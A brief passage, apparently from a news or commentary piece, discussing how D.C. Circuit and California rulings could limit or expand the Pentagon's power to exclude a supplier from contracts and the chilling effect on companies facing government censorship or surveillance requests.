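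Companies watch what happens to each other, so visibly punishing one could make all of them more willing to agree to government requests for censorship or surveillance. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the Pentagon will be able to exclude a supplier from its contracts without proving bad intent. If the California ruling also stands, the Pentagon won't be able to use the narrower law to make an example of a critic, or forbid its contractors to deal with that company at all.
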